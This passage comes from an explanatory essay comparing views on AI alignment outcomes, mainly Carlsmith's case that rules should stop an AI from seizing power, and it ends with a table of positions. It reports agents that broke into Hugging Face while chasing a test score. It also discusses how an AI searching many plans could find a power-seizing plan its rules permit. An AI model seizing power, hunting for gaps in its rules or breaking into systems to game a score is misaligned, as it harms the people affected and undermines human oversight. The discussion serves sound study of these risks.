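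The flaw can still matter if the AI is searching hard for ways to do something else, such as make money. Suppose its rules have an independent 99 percent chance of forbidding each plan that involves seizing power. The rules then have about a 5 percent chance of permitting at least one such plan if the AI can find 5, and will almost certainly permit at least one if it can find 1,000.

Carlsmith considers this one of the main difficulties, along with giving the rules the right weight. If the rules are too weak, the AI will break them when it has enough to gain, but rules that are too strong may make it too cautious to be useful. He is therefore more hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, which people can keep away from most opportunities to seize power. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange, poorly understood motives to restrain an AI smarter than people, and that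 early AI should help people find a better method.

He also takes some comfort from how well AI systems already follow instructions in unfamiliar situations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are evidence against this, though they seem to have been pursuing a test score rather than a hidden plan to remake the distant future.

### How the positions compare

These writers disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as success. The table shows what each position implies for the three standards of an acceptable outcome.

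| Position | Not a catastrophe | Good | Close to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace: AI values fall within the human range | Likely, if other people would also avoid one | About as likely as under other people | Possible, but the comparison with people doesn't guarantee it |
| Carlsmith's exceptions: the AI cares a little about people, whose needs are modest | Likely | Likely | Likely only by the standards of people with modest needs |
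| Moorhouse and MacAskill: people create a common-sense utopia | Yes, on most views | Yes, on most views | Probably not |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: developers build superintelligence with current methods | No | No | No |
| Carlsmith: AI follows instructions and refuses to seize power | This is the aim | Depends on what people do with its help | Depends on what people do with its help |

Grace could therefore be right that an AI can safely differ from people as much as they differ from one another, and Moorhouse and MacAskill could also be right that most human values would miss the best futures. For example, Ana might be glad to live in a world run by any of her nine neighbors and still think each of them would waste most of the stars' resources.
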